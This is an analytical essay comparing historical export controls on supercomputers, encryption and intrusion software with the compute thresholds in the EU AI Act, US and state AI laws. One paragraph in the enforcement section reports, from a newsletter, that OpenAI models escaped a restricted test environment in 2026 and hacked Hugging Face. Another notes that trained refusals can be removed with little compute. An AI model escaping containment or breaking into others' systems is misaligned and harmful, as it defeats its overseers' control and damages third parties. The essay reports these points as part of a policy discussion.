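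GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found the evidence weak. The Stanford team had not calculated what it would cost to control the supposedly uncontrollable machines, and its estimates of the number of sales at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. It had also not assessed what China or Russia could do with the computers, because the US government had not collected the information. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This criticism does not undermine the test itself, but applying it requires measuring both bounds, and in the 1990s nobody had measured either well.

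The government did not follow the test consistently. It set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, below the level its own study called uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that figure.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

The MTOPS limit applied to individual machines, so none of the ordinary computers in a cluster needed a licence. A cluster uses a network and software to have several computers work on parts of the same problem. By 2000 researchers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, two and a half times the new tier 3 limit of 28,000. GAO's examples included a cluster in India, a tier 3 country. On paper, five of the 6,100-MTOPS processors due that autumn would together have exceeded the limit.

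GAO called the whole system ineffective. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

But clusters were imperfect substitutes. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Clusters handle work well when it splits into independent pieces, but can run badly when the pieces must constantly exchange data. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) objected that raising the limit to 190,000 would give hostile countries machines they had struggled to build themselves. The Defense Department had concluded in 2001 that clusters were not equivalent to single supercomputers, while the State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible. GAO's two reports can be reconciled, because a control can fail to stop a determined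 government and still cause it considerable trouble.

By then the government was basing the limits on the market. It chose 28,000 MTOPS in 2000 because it expected 26,000-MTOPS computers to be common within months. It chose 190,000 because manufacturers predicted that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted the ten companies in 2002 and found that only one made them. Defense officials admitted that the figure was based on the market and their view of what they could control, rather than on any list of dangerous uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

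Enforcement also had problems. After the 1996 changes, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was civilian. GAO reported that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in the case and was fined $8.5 million. China did not allow inspections of exported computers until 1998, and by 2002 US officials had a backlog of more than 700 inspections. A completed inspection confirmed only where a computer was, not what its owner used it for.

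### The new measure, and the case for delay

In 2006 the United States adopted "adjusted peak performance", which Wassenaar members had agreed the previous December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overstated the performance of cheap chips by giving too much weight to short-word operations, which had become common for handling sound and video. The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second, and weights it by type of processor. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors.

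The new limit of 0.75 therefore allowed vector machines a peak speed of about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and machines with ordinary processors 2.5 trillion. The control now fell mainly on vector machines, which were rare and made by few companies. Officials chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so they were also admitting that there was much they could no longer control. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had again failed to give Congress the full security analysis the law required.

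The policy was partly successful. Goodman and colleagues thought it had worked remarkably well during the Cold War, when a handful of firms sold a few very expensive machines and the Soviet bloc secretly acquired hardly any. They also counted it as a success whenever an adversary got the same computing power later, at greater cost and with more uncertainty. The 1998 follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls still viable but much weaker than before. The policy delayed adversaries less once supercomputers shared their parts with office computers and were no longer a separate kind of machine.

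For AI, the test implies that a compute limit can work only while a hostile country's uncontrolled supply is too small to train a dangerous model. A buyer may be able to get around a limit on the speed of individual chips by linking many slower ones in a cluster, but a threshold on total training compute avoids this problem because it counts the operations of every machine in the run.

### Encryption and the length of a key

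Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys that an eavesdropper may have to try:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 keys

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 keys

For most of the 1990s the US State Department licensed exports of strong encryption software as munitions, under the same rules as weapons. From 1992 companies could get quick export approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption in the US and a 40-bit version abroad.

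Key length is in some ways ideal to regulate, because it is a whole number in the product's design and raises none of the arguments over measurement that surrounded MTOPS. But a key short enough for US intelligence to break was soon short enough for others to break. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from Netscape's export version in about eight days, using computers at his institute and two universities. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. In 1998 a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built for less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

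The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. In late 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain keys. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let programmers publish encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government.

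### Code in a book, and the Bernstein case

Export controls were harder to enforce on software than on supercomputers. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him.

Books were another way around the controls, because the government did not require a licence to export printed material. In 1994 the State Department let anyone export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, PGP's makers exported a new version legally by printing its code with error-checking characters on each line. Volunteers in Europe then laboriously scanned the pages and rebuilt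 the program.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it, but the government told him he needed a licence. He argued that source code is a language in which programmers express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence amounted to requiring government approval before publication. US courts rarely allow this under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government replied that it was regulating what code does when a computer runs it, whatever ideas the code may also express.

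A district judge sided with Bernstein in *Bernstein v. United States*, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The panel was concerned that officials had broad discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision that autumn so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though the decision is often remembered as settling the question. The government relaxed the rules before they could rehear it, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules.

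It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to the change in 2000. American companies were also losing patience, and they faced more and more foreign competitors. A team at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. The underlying mathematics was public, so a capable programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program without importing anything.

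Defenders of the controls could reply that delay was one of their purposes. Strong encryption existed in the early 1990s, but most people did not use it, because the popular programs came from American companies that wanted to sell a single product worldwide. This probably made eavesdropping easier for intelligence agencies for some years. But in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for 1990s exports, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. Breaking one such key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

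Like encryption software, model weights cannot be recalled once copies are abroad. But rebuilding weights from public knowledge takes an expensive training run, so a control may hold for longer if the developer keeps the file secret. Printing the weights in a book to get around the control would not work well either. Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes would fill about 540 million pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. A separate question is whether a court would treat weights as speech, as the judges treated Bernstein's code.

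### Intrusion software and the problem of defining a function

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their export control list. Journalists and human rights groups had found that governments were using commercial spyware from European companies, including Hacking Team in Italy and Gamma, the maker of FinFisher, against dissidents and reporters. The drafters had to describe what such software does, because its size and speed don't indicate whether it is dangerous.

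Their definition of "intrusion software" required the software to be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. The drafters excluded some legitimate tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find faults.

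The controls on intrusion software covered the systems for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with it, and the technology for developing it. The intended target was a spyware company's control console. The controls did not cover the intrusion software itself, because that would have made anyone whose infected laptop crossed a border an exporter.

Security researchers objected that this also described much of their work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to run outside instructions. This nearly matches the second part of the definition. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks using commercial tools that generate and deliver exploits. A detailed report of a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so a researcher might need a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer or to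 discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office.

These objections became urgent in May 2015, when BIS proposed a US version of the control. BIS offered few licence exceptions and indicated that it would generally refuse licences for products with certain features, including exploits for flaws still unknown to the software's maker. It received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan because of legal uncertainty over Wassenaar rules. The contest awards researchers prizes for demonstrating new flaws.

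BIS dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the US government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The members agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, excluded software that only delivers authorised updates, and narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, with a new licence exception for many cybersecurity exports.

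The 2017 exemptions depend on why someone is sharing the technology. This was probably unavoidable, because the same exploit can help a manufacturer fix a flaw or help a spy take advantage of it. But it meant that the control no longer depended only on what the technology does. Officials also had to judge the sender, the recipient and the purpose, as they do for most dual-use goods.

It is less clear whether the control has restrained the spyware trade. European governments adopted it well before the United States. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked emails exposed the company's customers. German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, though the company was already insolvent. Companies like these are easier to license than anonymous hackers, since they have offices,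 contracts and customers who need technical support. But licensing only helps if governments refuse some applications. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but has similar controls, licensed NSO Group's Pegasus spyware for export to governments that used it against journalists.

An AI rule based on hacking ability would face the same difficulty. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is also useful to the people who repair them, and a capability test cannot show whether the model's users will be attackers or defenders. Regulators could exempt defenders from the start, but they would then need a way to check who the defenders are.

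## Training-compute triggers in EU and US law

The supercomputer controls restricted machines based on their speed. The compute thresholds governments have written for AI since 2023 are milder. A developer whose model crosses a threshold can still train and sell it, but takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most detailed rules of this kind. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the companies that develop models that can do many different tasks and offer them in the EU. Every provider must, among other duties, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk is one that is specific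 to the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or safety.

### Capability as the legal test

*Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, lists two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Another article defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

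The EU AI Act sets a training-compute threshold only in Article 51(2), under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption can be rebutted, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can fall outside the systemic-risk class. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still belong in the class if it has high-impact capabilities.

In practice, compute has been nearly the only trigger. The European Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which are secondary rules it adopts under powers in the main law. Until it does, a provider has to notify the Commission only because of a compute figure, either for the model itself or for a large modification of a model already in the class, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).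 The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own interpretation.

The Commission also uses compute to decide which models are general-purpose. Its rough criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Capability again takes precedence over compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one narrow job.

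### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute use, including any training it does after release.

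The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission also advises it to describe the model's architecture, data and training methods. Safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, are not grounds for exemption, because in the Commission's view the risk remains and still needs managing.

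The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Rebuttal is therefore fairly unattractive to a company that wants to delay compliance, but useful to one whose inefficiently trained model is mediocre.

Rebutting the presumption should also become easier over time. The Commission treats the standard for high-impact capabilities as one that can change, and when it assesses a rebuttal it considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. A model just above 10^25 FLOP can hardly be among the most advanced if others used 50 times as much compute, unless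 its developer trained it far more efficiently. Its provider could have a good case for exemption even if the model is as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023.

### Designation by decision

The Commission can also put a model in the class itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission adds in its FAQ on the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

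The EU uses designation to cover models that the compute threshold wrongly excludes. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes individual decisions as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. This works only if the Commission finds out about such a model, whose provider has no compute figure to report.

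A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. Under *Article 52*, the European Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model by decision. Its online guide explains the procedure but doesn't list any designated models.

### What counts as training compute

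The Commission's guidelines cover several counting questions that the simple formula leaves open. Developers must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training and fine-tuning. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of it. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

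Developers can leave out the compute they spend on safety tests and other diagnostics, and on experiments whose only benefit is what the researchers learn. They can also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is already public, because nobody can reliably tell that data apart from the rest of the internet.

More surprisingly, a developer that uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, does not count the compute that went into training the stronger model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. Unless generating the answers took a great deal of compute, the small model stays below the threshold, though much of its ability came from a training run that used 50 times the threshold. But if the large model's training compute counted in full,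 every small model distilled from a large one would cross the threshold, however weak it was.

Providers can estimate the total with the 6 × N × D formula or from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips rather than parameters, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's theoretical top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the fraction of that speed it reaches. The Commission's example uses H100 chips, rated at 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

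All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so shorter numbers get no discount as they did under the old MTOPS formula.

The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. This error is small compared with the differences between models, and choices about what to include could easily change the total by more. The guidelines settle some of those choices, but the total still depends heavily on definitions.

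### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. If each became a provider with the full set of duties, the rules would cover a huge number of small changes. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

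A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU threshold for a new systemic-risk model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would qualify and called the rule primarily forward-looking.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Oddly, someone who modifies a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could use about 1.7 × 10^26 before becoming its provider if the original developer has published the total, but only a fiftieth of that if the developer has kept it secret.

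The more serious weakness is that a modification can be dangerous even if it uses little compute. Removing a model's trained refusals takes far less compute than teaching it language and science, since the knowledge is already in the weights. The one-third rule is based on the amount of new training, which is a reasonable guide to how much ability the model might have gained but a poor guide to whether somebody has disabled its protections. The Commission's broader wording about a significant change in systemic risk could cover such a case, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

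### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, not counting variants of the same base model separately. It thinks another 22 are below that threshold but cannot rule out that they reach it. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026.

Epoch AI places only nine of the 33 estimates in its high-precision category. Many developers no longer publish their parameter counts or data sizes, so Epoch AI often has to infer training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

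The EU uses compute as a sign of capability because compute is supposed to be easier to measure, yet outsiders are using capability to guess the compute. The developer has much better figures, and the Commission can demand them, but a journalist or a rival company usually cannot check whether a provider should have notified the Commission.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models over 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central forecast of about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with lower and higher scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has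 grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, two years after a threshold is set at the level of the leading models, new leading models would use 25 times that much compute.

Experts and EU governments have asked the Commission to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to doing so, though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The Commission can change the threshold itself, and Article 51 directs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to deal with implementation delays, but in late November the Commission's website still gave the threshold as 10^25.

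One argument for leaving the threshold unchanged is that models remain as dangerous after others overtake them, and the Commission can exempt weak ones individually. But a small office then has to process a growing number of notifications, many of them about models no longer considered advanced. Raising the threshold would match the Act's definition, which is based on the most advanced models. Whether it would also match the danger depends on whether society has learned to cope with the older ones.

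### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

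Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Formal technical standards would give them more legal certainty, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps updated.

The AI safety unit that holds these powers has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like.

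The same newsletter reports that OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was unclear whether the AI Act applied, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. But the Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and it wants providers to assess systemic risks throughout that life. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may still cover models they never release publicly. A compute threshold can identify a model before it exists, but this is less useful if the developer's duties are uncertain until the model goes on sale.

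### A benchmark score in place of compute

Since capability is the legal test, the Commission could try to measure it directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) proposed a way to do this in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The proposal is outside advice that the Commission has not adopted as its position.

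The proposal would combine the results of several public benchmarks into one score. The suggested set includes MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming problems). It would also include samples from two tests of longer tasks, one on fixing real software and the other on building machine-learning systems.

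The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method. The regulator starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales the columns so that they are comparable. The method then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum works as a rough measure of general ability. Using the first four benchmarks and more than 30 models, the researchers got:

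Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The regulator picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough to cover, and that model's score becomes the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. Take an imaginary model that gets 80% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 80% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval:

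2.08 + 1.96 + 1.84 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 2.41

It is well above the line. Another with 65%, 40%, 45% and 80% would score about 0.37 and fall below it.

To save money, providers could stop testing weak models early. In the researchers' example, a provider runs MMLU-Pro first and stops if the model scores below 65%. The next thresholds are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH, and the expensive tests are required only for models that pass.

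The score would cover a model that reached high ability with little compute, and exclude one that used a lot of compute without becoming very capable. But it goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might already have stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. They recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, which would be demanding for a regulator that has not changed any numbers since 2024.

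To discourage cheating, the proposal would prescribe how to run each test and forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got a much better result than the provider, the regulator's result would override the provider's. The researchers also expect reputation to help, because customers look at the same benchmarks and would think less of a model with a low score. That is a good point about well-known public tests, but reputation would do little to deter a company that builds a model only for its own use.

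Finally, the score measures general ability, not any particular danger. A model that is excellent at mathematics but ignorant of biology could score the same as one with the opposite strengths. This is acceptable for the AI Act, because the legal question is whether a model ranks among the most advanced.

### The US order of 2023

The US government set a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would not have covered them even if they could help design a dangerous virus.

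The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days.

As in the EU, the order defined the models of concern by capability, as those that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The compute thresholds were an interim way to identify these models until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions. Companies above the thresholds had to report on their training, how they protected the weights and the results of red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished a permanent reporting rule.

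### State laws that add money to compute

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which became the California Report.

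California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

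The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a cost condition instead, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train their most advanced models. It also included models distilled from a covered model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue condition. An Illinois law also considers both compute and revenue.

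| Rule | Compute condition | Money condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, with a separate rule for distilled models | More than $100 million in compute costs |
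| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |

California's use of compute is cruder than the EU's. A developer in California cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is weak, and the state has no power to designate a strong model trained with less than 10^26 operations. The advantage is that a company needs only two numbers to know whether the heavier duties apply.

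Those duties apply only to developers that meet both conditions, so the revenue test can only reduce the number covered. Its attraction is that large companies can afford to comply, while universities and young companies are spared the paperwork. But it also means lighter rules for a start-up that trains a very dangerous model before it has many customers. Revenue is also an odd guide to danger in a field where companies raise billions from investors before they sell products.

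### Compute as a first filter

One objection to all these rules is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler largely accept this, so they would use compute only as a first filter before capability tests. In their view, crossing a threshold might require a developer to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, but it should not by itself determine whether the developer must restrict access or withhold the model.

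Compute is a reasonable basis for requiring notification but not for blocking a model, because false positives and false negatives have different consequences at each stage. Notifying a regulator about a harmless model wastes a few days of work, so many false positives are acceptable. Blocking a harmless model is expensive, so it calls for better evidence than a count of operations. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold mostly leaves small developers alone.

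If testing begins only above 10^26 operations, nobody has a duty to test a capable model trained with 10^25, however good the tests are. Evidence that the filter misses capable models therefore weakens the case for this scheme more than evidence that some large models are harmless. Heim and Koessler propose setting the threshold low enough, updating it regularly and adding other measures where compute is a bad guide. The lower US threshold for biological models was one attempt to do this, and the EU's power of designation is another.

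The EU only partly follows their plan. Once a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, all the systemic-risk duties apply at once, and the provider has to argue for an exemption. But most of those duties require the provider to investigate risks and respond to what it finds, so the safeguards depend on the results.

Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position in the California Report. They sort possible thresholds into four groups, which measure the developer, the cost of the model, its capabilities or its effects on the world. They find training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but for most purposes they would combine it with others. The right choice depends on the policy's purpose. For instance, there is little reason to base whistleblower protections on one model's benchmark scores, while a rule about harm to the public might take account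 of how many people use a model. They also want lawmakers to be able to change which measure is used, as well as the value at which it applies. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring a state agency to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a company's research spending, set at $1 billion a year, rather than on any model. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, lose valuable research secrets to a spy, or fail to notice an employee misusing a system. A law that waits for a particular model to reach the market may apply too late to address any of these. A company also produces many models, each with several versions, and a regulator using a model-based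 trigger has to decide which of them are new. The EU's rules on modifications and model lifecycles show how much work this takes.

A spending trigger is also more robust to changes in technology. If developers get more ability from post-training, or from using more compute for each answer, a training-compute threshold may count a smaller share of their compute even though their total spending has not fallen. A company might also adjust a single training run to stay just under a compute threshold, but it is unlikely to halve its research budget to avoid a safety law.

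Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of general company thresholds such as the number of employees, because a small firm can build a powerful model and a huge one may do hardly any AI work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only spending on advanced AI, which excludes huge firms that do little of it. Their threshold can still miss small developers, because someone who distils a leading model or strips the protections from an open-weight one can spend far less than $1 billion and still produce a dangerous model.

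The best defense of compute triggers is that new dangers will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most, so regulating them gives the government its earliest warning. This is a good reason to regulate those companies, but once the same dangerous abilities become cheap, a law aimed only at the biggest spenders would cover a shrinking share of the people able to cause harm, and lawmakers would need another trigger for the rest.

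## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

A compute filter works only if models trained with more compute are usually more capable. The main evidence for this comes from scaling laws, equations that predict a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from the size of its training run.

### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

Jared Kaplan and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, published an influential set of scaling laws in 2020. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute rose, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

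Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more data, the loss falls to 1.86. Another factor of ten brings it to 1.81, and each further tenfold increase helps less than the one before. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the formula's constants, though not in its general shape.

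A lower loss does not by itself show what a model can do. In 2024 David Owen, also at Epoch AI, used smaller models to predict the benchmark results of models trained with ten times the compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a large collection of tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Governments worry about particular abilities such as hacking, and compute predicts those much less well than it predicts general ability. Some skills also seem to improve suddenly as compute increases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* found that GPT-3 models could do almost no three-digit addition until they reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply, although critics have argued that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates such jumps.

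Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are also evidence for the link. They come within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would be unlikely if compute and scores were unrelated. But a scaling law describes one training method at one time, and the methods keep changing.

### Algorithmic progress

Developers steadily reach the same ability with less compute by improving data, architectures and training procedures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the pace, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). The last column applies each rate to an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP.

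| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the compute needed to halve | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 2.8 times | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3 times | 7.5 months | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Amodei | About 4 times | 6 months | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |

With a halving time of eight months, two years contain three halvings:

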